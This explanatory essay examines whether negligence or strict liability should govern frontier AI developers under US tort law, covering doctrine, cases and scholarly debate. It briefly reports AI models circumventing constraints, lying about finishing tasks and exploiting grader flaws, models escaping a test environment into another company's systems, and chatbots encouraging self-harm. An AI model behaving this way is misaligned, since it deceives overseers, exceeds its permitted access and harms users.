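# Negligence versus strict liability for frontier AI development under US tort law

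## US tort law and frontier AI development: the basics

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money damages. American courts use two main rules for accidental harm. Negligence requires a defendant to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires it to pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Courts have decided very few cases about such models, and scholars who have studied the question disagree about which rule should govern their developers.

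The answer matters because little other law constrains careless developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the regulation of frontier development "anemic and haphazard". California and New York have passed statutes that require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, but there is no general system of licensing or inspection. Tort law applies without such a system because it covers risky conduct of every kind by default, including conduct that nobody had thought of when courts decided the leading cases.

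### What a plaintiff must prove

A tort suit begins when the injured person, the plaintiff, files a complaint against the defendant. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and a jury decides whatever the parties do not settle. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most viable claims settle, so new precedents arrive slowly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide after he had used a chatbot. A federal trial court in Florida declined to dismiss the case in 2025, and the press reported a settlement in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence.

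To win in negligence, a plaintiff must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is seldom in doubt in cases of bodily injury or property damage, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their conduct foreseeably endangers, even without a contract. Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The breach must have caused the injury, and the injury must be of a kind for which courts award damages. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial or emotional loss. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries normally decide the other elements. In a strict liability case, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, but must still prove causation and damage and show that the case belongs to a category to which strict liability applies.

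Blasting is the standard illustration of the difference between negligence and strict liability, and Porcaro (2026) uses it for AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Suppose a contractor blasting rock for a tunnel surveys the rock, keeps the charge small, lays heavy mats over the drill holes, closes the road and sounds a siren. A stone still clears the mats and breaks a passerby's arm. She would lose a negligence claim and pay her own hospital bill because, although the contractor owed her a duty and its blast broke her arm, it did everything a reasonable contractor would have done and so did not breach that duty. She would win under strict liability, where the contractor's precautions are no defense.

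If the contractor forgot the mats, the plaintiff can win under either rule, but she can win in negligence only if mats would have stopped the stone, because the carelessness itself must have caused the injury. The choice of rule therefore changes the outcome when the defendant was careful but still caused harm, and when it was careless but the plaintiff cannot prove it. Both situations could be common with frontier models, because developers cannot guarantee that the models will behave safely and outsiders can hardly inspect how they work. The risk that remains after reasonable care is called residual risk. Victims bear the resulting losses under negligence, while strict liability shifts them to whoever runs the activity.

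Three forms of strict liability are relevant to frontier AI development. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities (called "ultrahazardous" in older cases), which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Products liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, under a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards. The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's tort even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully.

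### Who makes the law

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges develop most of it case by case. Each of the fifty states has its own version, so outcomes can differ considerably. Federal courts often hear tort suits between citizens of different states, and they apply state rules when they do. States have taken very different positions on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they could split similarly over developers whose models help criminals.

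The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarize the case law as numbered rules with commentary. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts adopt Restatement rules often enough that lawyers on both sides base arguments on them. For example, the tests for an abnormally dangerous activity come from the Second and Third Restatements of Torts, which differ.

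Legislatures can change any of this by statute. California has already barred defendants from arguing, as a defense to civil liability, that the AI acted autonomously. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a more ambitious model bill for state lawmakers. The bill would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts in a state that enacted it would no longer have to decide that question. It is only a proposal and does not bind any court. Ramakrishnan writes that, under current law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Establishing strict liability for frontier models would therefore require a court decision or new legislation.

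### Where a developer creates risk

Frontier models can cause harm before commercial release as well as after it, whereas most familiar product cases start from a sale. Ramakrishnan considers the whole process, from the first training run to the finished service, because a liability rule that attaches only to release would miss several ways that harm can occur.

A model is a very large mathematical function whose weights are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Engineers begin training with weights chosen more or less at random. A learning algorithm then feeds in a piece of text, such as the opening words of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, over much of the text on the internet, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else.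 No one writes out a model's behavior instruction by instruction, as programmers do with ordinary software, and even its makers understand the weights poorly. A plaintiff will therefore probably not find a careless line of code, and will have to examine how the company chose data, what it tested, and what it did about the results.

The next stage is capability enhancement. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards high-scoring outputs. Since early 2025 they have disclosed heavy use of it on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and coding. They let the model work longer on hard questions and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, which turns a text predictor into an agent that can act on other people's systems. Developers also install many of their safeguards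 at this stage, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. However, Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which companies acknowledged that their models had circumvented constraints and lied to users about finishing tasks. METR attributed this to training incentives, since a model can score well by exploiting flaws in an automated grader.

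A trained model's weights are kept in storage, and anyone who copies them has the model. Possible thieves include disgruntled or bribed employees, criminal hackers and hostile states. Poor security could therefore put a model in the hands of people who would do great damage with it, even if the company never released it.

Developers also deploy models inside their own firms, mainly to speed up AI research and increasingly to automate it. They also use models to test and monitor other models, and Ramakrishnan thinks they might one day use them for directly profitable work such as trading on financial markets. These uses involve no customers, but they can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro, relying on Reuters, says OpenAI took nearly a week to realize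 that it was responsible.

Developers can release a model in several ways. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or programming interface. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests, verify users' identities, correct faults and cut off access. These controls are imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but a developer that keeps the weights can still respond to problems it discovers.

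An open-weight release (often called "open-source") puts the model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. People with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by further fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. The developer may not even know everything the model can do, because inexpensive modifications sometimes bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. But open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internals, which they generally cannot do through a programming interface, and may reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. How courts should count these benefits is one of the harder questions in this area.

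Some release arrangements fall between closed and open, giving some people more access, or earlier access, than others. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities and let selected organizations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, use it first.

### Three routes to harm

Harm can reach a victim from these points through malfunction, misuse, or theft or escape. These routes should be treated separately because the developer's share of the blame differs for each.

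A malfunction is harmful behavior that plainly departs from what people may legitimately expect of a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. A chatbot also malfunctions if it encourages a teenager to kill himself, and the parents who sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025 make similar allegations. Often no one meant to do wrong. The developer is then the natural defendant, but it is difficult to show what it should have done differently.

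In misuse cases, the harm comes from what a person does with the model, which may work exactly as designed. In another of the hypothetical cases in the 2024 article, a company releases a system without assessing how criminals could exploit it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not have built alone. Misuse can also be careless. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university adapts a developer's model badly for diagnosing rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient as a result. In both cases, a court must decide whether the developer should be liable for what another wrongdoer did. Strict liability looks most severe for misuse, because a developer would have to pay for crimes that it had made every reasonable effort to prevent.

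In a theft or an escape, the model gets out without anyone having decided to release it, either because a thief copies the weights or because the model breaks through the company's containment. In the third hypothetical case, an escape, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a worm, which gets out through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. There is no sale and no user, so legal rules about products and customers fit awkwardly or not at all. The routes can overlap, since a thief will usually go on to misuse the model and an agent that escapes has malfunctioned, so a plaintiff may well plead more than one.

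### Weil, Ramakrishnan and the American Law Institute

The main scholarly dispute is between Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and defends negligence. Weil made the case for reform in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. In a summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in current law: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that developers impose risks on strangers and will properly account for those risks only if they expect to pay for them. Weil returned to the subject in July 2026 with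 *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the fullest response from the other side, argues that strict liability could suppress benefits that models bring to people who never pay the developer. It also argues that negligence can cover internal use, theft and open release, which products liability in particular would struggle to address. Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants courts to extend negligence in several respects, and he believes that no liability rule can replace regulation that acts before harm occurs. Both scholars would hold a careless developer liable, but they disagree about who should bear the risk that remains despite reasonable care and how much a plaintiff should have to prove.

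Ramakrishnan is also working on the most prominent attempt to give courts guidance, the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute announced the project in 2024, with Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as its reporters, the scholars who write the drafts. The project will produce Principles, which recommend rules to courts and lawmakers, rather than a Restatement. Geistfeld explained at the time that there were too few decided cases to restate. He expected courts to have trouble with features of AI such as its opaque decision-making, the many firms in its supply chain and the range of uses for a single model.

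The American Law Institute has limited the project to bodily injury and property damage, leaving copyright, defamation and privacy to separate work. That scope would cover a death that followed a chatbot's advice, but it might not cover data theft by a runaway agent unless physical damage also occurred. The project is still in progress, and the finished Principles will have legal force only to the extent that courts and legislatures adopt them.

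## Duty and reasonable care: how negligence applies to an AI developer

The first two elements of a negligence claim, duty and breach, raise different problems for AI developers. Duty is harder to establish when a criminal uses a model to cause harm than when the model itself injures someone. Breach is hard to prove in both situations because courts have almost never had to decide what a reasonable frontier developer does.

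### The general duty of care

The general duty of reasonable care in section 7 of the Third Restatement covers training runs, the storage of weights and internal deployments as well as public releases. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, no statute gives software a general exemption from tort liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it does not cover software in general.

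*Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, is an early application of the general duty. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the chatbot's inherent risks and so created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge decided only whether the complaint stated a valid claim, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

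Negligence covers only foreseeable injuries. Abungu (2026) thinks this limit is hard to apply when an autonomous agent causes the harm. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement to the Senate, warned that courts may treat harm from a model's unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and deny liability. For most frontier models this risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Leading developers test whether their models can hack or help with biological weapons, and they publish results. A company that has measured how well its model hacks can hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable. The risk is greater for harms that nobody thought to test for.

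### Harm done by people who misuse a model

Older courts often held that a deliberate crime broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the victim's injury, so only the criminal was liable. Section 19 of the Third Restatement reflects the modern view that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's improper conduct. A landlord who leaves a building's front door broken for months may therefore be liable if an intruder attacks a tenant.

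However, foreseeability alone does not make the defendant careless. The commentary to section 19 illustrates this with sellers of cars and guns. A car dealer knows that some buyers will drive drunk, and a gun dealer knows that some guns will be used in crimes. An ordinary sale is still not careless, because the chance that any one buyer will hurt someone is low and the dealer could eliminate it only by refusing to sell to anyone. A sale becomes careless if the dealer has reason to distrust the particular buyer, as when a car dealer hands the keys to a visibly drunk customer. This tort is called negligent entrustment.

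The same reasoning suggests that a developer is not careless merely because it knows that some of its many users are criminals. But ignoring an account that repeatedly asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen could well be careless. A developer also has many options the car dealer lacks. It can train the model to refuse, scan requests automatically, verify users' identities, or give the riskiest capabilities only to vetted users. These measures are all much less burdensome than withdrawing the model, so a plaintiff will try to show that the developer omitted one of them. Most of them are unavailable after an open-weight release, so the plaintiff may then have to argue that the release itself was careless.

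### When judges rule that there is no duty

A judge can end a misuse suit before trial by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Such a ruling covers a whole class of claims. It protects even a careless defendant, because the jury never considers the defendant's conduct. The Third Restatement reserves no-duty rulings for exceptional cases in which a clear principle or policy justifies denying liability. It discourages judges from basing these rulings on foreseeability, which it would leave to juries. Many state courts, including California's, still weigh foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists.

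Gun litigation is the best-known example. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a federal jury found that several manufacturers had been careless in marketing and distributing handguns. New York's highest court then ruled in 2001 that manufacturers owed no duty of care in marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court was concerned about the very large pool of possible plaintiffs and the fact that each gun had passed through several hands between the factory and the crime. Congress went further in 2005 and barred most such suits.

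*Hamilton* is a weaker precedent for developers that keep their weights private. A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, whereas the developer of a closed model receives every request a criminal sends and can refuse to answer. An open-weight developer is much closer to the gun maker's position, so it might have a better argument against a duty than a closed developer has, even though it has given up more safeguards. Some judges would surely find that result perverse.

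Two cases about drivers and phones involve software more directly. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling service, hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have installed a lockout for drivers that it had already patented. A California appeals court ruled that Apple owed them no duty, partly because of the burden that liability would put on a useful technology. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver injured a man in a crash, allegedly while speeding and using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed. Georgia's highest court allowed his design claim to continue and rejected the argument that a manufacturer's duty ends whenever a third party misuses its product. The facts differ, since Snapchat's feature allegedly encouraged speeding and FaceTime did not. A developer that left out a known safeguard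 could still expect different treatment in the two states.

Judges also use no-duty rulings to limit total liability, which matters most for catastrophes. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant had fallen on dark stairs in his apartment building during New York City's 1977 blackout. A jury in another case had found the electric utility, Con Edison, grossly negligent. The tenant had suffered an ordinary bodily injury, which the general duty is supposed to cover. New York's highest court still ruled that Con Edison owed him no duty, because his landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The court wanted to keep the utility's liability manageable. A developer whose agent blacked out a city would probably cite *Strauss*. Its opponents could answer that Con Edison had failed to supply a service, while the developer had actively caused the damage. Van der Merwe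 and colleagues note that judges sometimes reject liability as "enormous" or "indeterminate", so the risk of such a ruling may be highest when the harm is largest.

### Measuring reasonable care

If the judge accepts that a duty exists, the jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand considered the burden of keeping someone aboard (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the loss if it did (L). He reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless when B is less than P times L.

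Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the comparison should use the reduction in probability:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose a developer could install a monitoring system for $30 million. Without it, there is a 3% chance that criminals will use the model to cause $2 billion of damage. The system would cut that chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm from $60 million to $20 million. Omitting the system is careless because it costs less than the $40 million of expected harm it would prevent.

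Now suppose the developer installs the system and considers adding human reviewers for $15 million, which would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. The reviewers would prevent only $10 million in expected harm, so a reasonable developer may do without them. The remaining $20 million of expected harm is the residual risk that Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about.

The burden of a precaution includes losses to other people as well as the developer's own spending. A filter that blocks hacking requests will also block some requests from people who repair security holes, and a jury may weigh their loss against the filter's benefits. Negligence can therefore account for the wider benefits that Ramakrishnan fears strict liability would suppress.

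The arithmetic is much less certain in practice, because nobody can precisely measure the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe. The $30 million system breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the defense's expert persuades the jury that it would have cut the risk from 3% to 2%, it saves only $20 million in expected harm, and omitting it was reasonable. Juries rarely do such calculations, though. Judges generally tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, given the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of the precaution. The standard is objective, so a developer's sincere belief that its model was harmless does not excuse it if a reasonable developer would have known better.

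### Custom, safety frameworks and statutes

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, much of a trial would probably concern what other developers did and what the defendant had promised or was legally required to do. Matching other developers' practices, keeping its promises or complying with the law would not automatically protect a developer.

| Point of comparison | If the developer met it | If the developer fell short |
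|---|---|---|
| Industry custom | Evidence of care, which the jury may reject | Strong evidence of carelessness |
| The developer's own safety framework | Evidence of care, worth little if the framework is weak | Usually admissible as evidence of carelessness, but not conclusive |
| NIST guidance (voluntary) | Evidence of care | Evidence of carelessness if the guidance covers the omitted precaution |
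| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Evidence of care, but no immunity | Powerful or conclusive evidence if the statute aims to prevent this kind of harm; otherwise little weight |

The leading case on custom is another of Hand's opinions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device. A developer therefore cannot defend itself solely by showing that its competitors were equally lax.

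Weil doubts that this principle will help many victims. In the magazine Noema, he predicts that a developer that does the standard fine-tuning, testing and evaluation is unlikely to be liable if someone later bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He thinks this is probably true even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He is right that juries give custom great weight, but the engineers' knowledge would be damaging evidence if a better safeguard existed at a reasonable price, as radios did in 1928. His prediction is strongest where no such safeguard existed, since the plaintiff would then have to argue that a reasonable company would not have released the model at all.

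Frontier AI also differs from towing in that it has very few companies, and the usual outside experts may not be independent of them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. These ties could limit the value of industry standards and expert testimony, and a jury without technical training would depend heavily on both.

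Several developers publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents identify dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards the company intends to apply when a model reaches them. If a developer skipped a test its framework required, the plaintiff could usually show the jury the framework. But courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would penalize companies for promising more than the law requires.

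SB 53, California's statute on safety frameworks and incident reports, may give these promises more legal weight. Since January 2026, it has required the largest frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can establish carelessness if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that broke its own framework also broke SB 53 and should therefore face this presumption.

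This argument has several weaknesses. Only California's attorney general can collect the statute's penalties, although courts have often borrowed standards of care from laws that private citizens cannot enforce. The framework requirements concern catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, so a court could easily conclude that they were not written to prevent one teenager's suicide. The violation must also have caused the injury, and filing an incident report late would seldom cause one.

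SB 53 may help plaintiffs less directly. Ramakrishnan points to a legislative finding in the act that public safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The finding does not create a duty, but a plaintiff could cite it against a no-duty ruling. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), SB 53 leaves open how courts should divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer.

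New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a plaintiff injured before then will not be able to rely on it. New York courts treat the violation of a state safety statute as negligence in itself, which could make a relevant breach more serious there than in California.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers how to govern, assess and manage risk in general terms. A jury could learn from it that a careful company assesses its risks, but not whether a particular model needed a particular filter. NIST has also drafted more specific guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which would be more useful to an expert witness. Courts commonly admit such voluntary standards as evidence, so NIST can influence liability even though it cannot punish developers.

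Legislatures could give compliance more weight by making it a complete defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise caution, because developers would then have less reason to do more than the rules require, and safety practices might stop improving.

### A malpractice standard for AI developers

Some scholars would judge developers against competent members of their profession rather than against an ordinary reasonable person. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues that debates about AI safety have concentrated on the technology and neglected the people who design, test and maintain it. Ramakrishnan names Choi and Chinmayi Sharma as the main advocates of a professional standard modeled on medical malpractice. Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) would also require engineers to be licensed and have the profession develop technical standards and police itself.

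The change would be substantial because custom carries more weight in malpractice cases. A doctor who follows accepted practice normally wins, and the patient normally needs another doctor to testify that the treatment fell below it. On that standard, the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would probably have won. Courts rarely make exceptions, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye doctors liable for not giving a 32-year-old patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

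Malpractice law defers to doctors because competent practitioners disagree on difficult medical judgments and juries are poorly placed to choose between them. Training a frontier model involves similar judgments. But doctors also have licensing boards, a common education and thousands of colleagues who do not work for the defendant. Frontier AI has no licensing, and a few competing companies employ many of the people who know what normal practice is. Until that changes, a court that adopted the malpractice standard would risk letting those companies decide how careful they must be. In a longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi favors strict liability while the technology is new and would later reserve the professional standard for matters on which experts have not reached agreement.

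### Does existing law reach large-scale harm?

The most detailed early answer is RAND's 65-page report from 2024, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. They examine what liability American law already imposes on developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help others cause it. They describe the main doctrines and apply them to AI development, starting with negligence, then products liability, abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance, the First Amendment and Section 230. Because their method is legal analysis, their conclusions are predictions about how courts will reason, and very few decided cases could confirm them at the time.

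Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers face considerable liability, particularly if they do not use rigorous safety procedures. In their analysis, the general duty of care covers mass disasters as well as smaller accidents. A careless developer could face suits in many states at once, under different rules, and the damages could bankrupt it. Because trials are expensive and juries unpredictable, the developer would also have strong reasons to settle.

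They are less confident about misuse. They find that most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if that misconduct was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts in practice require it to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse. Public debate about AI misuse, and the precautions leading developers already take against it, would help a plaintiff prove foreseeability. In 2024, a developer could still reply that many of these dangers were new and had never materialized.

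Because custom is important, the report advises developers to reduce their liability by testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them to avoid unsafe behavior, monitoring use through their programming interfaces, protecting the weights from theft, building robust safeguards against misuse, and releasing models in ways that make those safeguards difficult for others to remove. A company that omits common precautions without substituting something comparably rigorous is more likely to lose. According to the report, careful developers can also raise the standard for everyone by publicizing new safety methods and adopting them through industry bodies, because courts may then treat those methods as the custom when judging less careful competitors.

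Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey do not think this is enough. Uncertainty about the law could make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore their liability. A company with unusually optimistic views may dismiss a serious risk however large the potential damages are. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent the largest disasters. They suggest that lawmakers clarify liability, set minimum safety requirements for especially risky development, or do both.

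Several of the report's uncertainties have narrowed since 2024. The argument that misuse has never happened is now much weaker, at least for hacking. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article cites a Bloomberg story that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one model had reached that level. Ramakrishnan knows of no successful biological attack carried out with a model's help, but a developer would find it very hard to persuade a jury that nobody could have foreseen one.

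Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. The following month, First County Bank brought another, which alleges that ChatGPT validated a psychotic man's delusions about his mother before he killed her. That case tests whether OpenAI can be liable to a victim who was not the user. These suits concern harm to individuals, so they do not show how a court would treat a disaster with thousands of victims.

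Legislatures have also passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a California statute that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Researchers at RAND have paid more attention to measures that supplement tort law. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) recommends concentrating on approaches that do not need the federal government, and suggests disclosure programs and legal protection for outside researchers as near-term improvements. Better disclosure would also help plaintiffs, who often cannot tell from outside a company which precautions it omitted.

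## Proving fault and causation, and the losses negligence does not cover

Even full disclosure might not explain why a model misbehaved. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. A plaintiff who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the injury, and negligence law does not compensate every kind of loss.

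### Proving breach from outside the company

Some scholars think AI's opacity makes negligence a poor fit. Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that legal tests of intent and causation fail when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its decision. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, raised a related concern about people who rely on AI tools. A doctor who cannot see how a diagnostic tool works may be unable to tell when it is wrong, so calling her careless for following it is hard. Huberman warned that a learning machine's harmful behavior may be impossible to trace to wrongdoing by its designer, manufacturer or user.

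Ramakrishnan thinks such worries are exaggerated, because a court does not need to understand a neural network to judge the company that built it. In suits over ordinary cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the vehicle and the vehicle's fatality rate. When an employer puts a dangerous driver on the road, the jury hears about his training and accident record, and nobody has to explain what happened in his brain. Selbst's argument also applies less strongly to developers than to the users he wrote about, because developers decide on data, testing and release, and a plaintiff can demand their records of those decisions.

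The complaint in *Raine* suggests what such records might contain. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by one day and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for dangerous behavior. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A jury could decide which account is right without understanding the model's internal workings.

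Ramakrishnan's reply is less convincing when a developer tested its model well and the model still failed. Weil argues in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* that negligence then has "no purchase", because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a woman who died after taking a diet drug, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A plaintiff might meet this demanding test if a developer openly released a model that could design pathogens, but could hardly meet it for a chatbot that helped millions of people and injured a few.

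Proving breach is expensive even when the plaintiff has a good case, which Ramakrishnan calls the proof-of-breach problem. He expects that the victim of an egregious malfunction will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But she must pay for the search, and the cost and uncertainty reduce what she can get in a settlement. If proving breach costs $500,000, it is not worth suing over a $400,000 injury, however careless the developer was. Independent expert witnesses may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that outside testing organizations depend on the frontier companies for access to models, and that staff who used to work at those companies may still own shares in them.

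Weil would use strict liability to avoid this problem. He considers it easier for courts to administer because they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. He is right about this element, but plaintiffs would still have to prove the others, and causation could be just as difficult.

### Proving that more care would have prevented the injury

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, she ends up in the hospital, and she proves that the developer did too little testing. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil objects to negligence because the user would still have to prove that the missing tests would have prevented her injury. Releasing the chatbot clearly caused the injury, but she must link the injury to the inadequate testing because that was the developer's mistake. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation, and the passerby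 in the blasting example faced it when the contractor forgot the mats.

Her proof has several steps. The tests must have been able to reveal the fault, the developer must have been willing to act on the result, and the resulting change must have been enough to stop this particular answer. Suppose her expert puts the probabilities at 80%, 80% and 75%. The probability that all three hold is:

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.48

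The plaintiff narrowly loses even though each step was probable, because she must show that all the steps together are more likely than not. Juries seldom multiply probabilities, but a good defense lawyer would attack every step. The last step is particularly hard to prove with an opaque model, since nobody can be sure how further training would have changed one answer. Under strict liability, she would have to prove only that the chatbot's advice caused her injury.

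Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof they require when faced with this difficulty. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can hardly prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning that did not exist. Many courts apply a "heeding presumption" and assume that she would have. A court could extend the presumption to tests the developer failed to run, and assume that the developer would have acted on a bad result. This seems reasonable, because a developer that contested the presumption would have to tell the jury that it would have ignored evidence of danger.

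In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a Navy hospital had mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The drug might have caused the disease even at the correct dose, so her husband had to show that the excess was responsible. A federal appeals court upheld a judgment in his favor. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury or trial judge may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

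On this reasoning, a developer that skipped its tests for conversations about suicide would have trouble denying causation if its chatbot then encouraged a user to kill himself. But the type of carelessness must match the type of harm. If the developer had skipped only its tests for help with biological weapons, the suicide would not support an inference that this carelessness caused the death. Even when the two match, a jury may decline to infer causation.

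Some courts have gone further and made the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened, so it was unclear whether a lifeguard would have saved them. California's highest court put the burden of proof on the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that carelessly failed to log its AI agents' actions would be in a similar position, since its carelessness would be the reason the evidence was missing.

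A different gap arises when the victim cannot tell whose product hurt her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell developed tumors that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not identify which of the drug's many manufacturers had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and made each liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the doses her mother took.

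Victims of an attack using an open-weight model might also be unable to identify the model, because the attacker would have run it on his own computers. *Sindell* would probably not help them much. Every company made DES to the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the danger each had created. Models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards, so download counts are a poor measure of the danger each one creates. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for guns in *Hamilton*, partly because guns are not interchangeable. Ramakrishnan thinks asbestos litigation is the more important precedent in practice, because courts in those cases radically loosened the usual requirements for proving causation for a very large number of victims.

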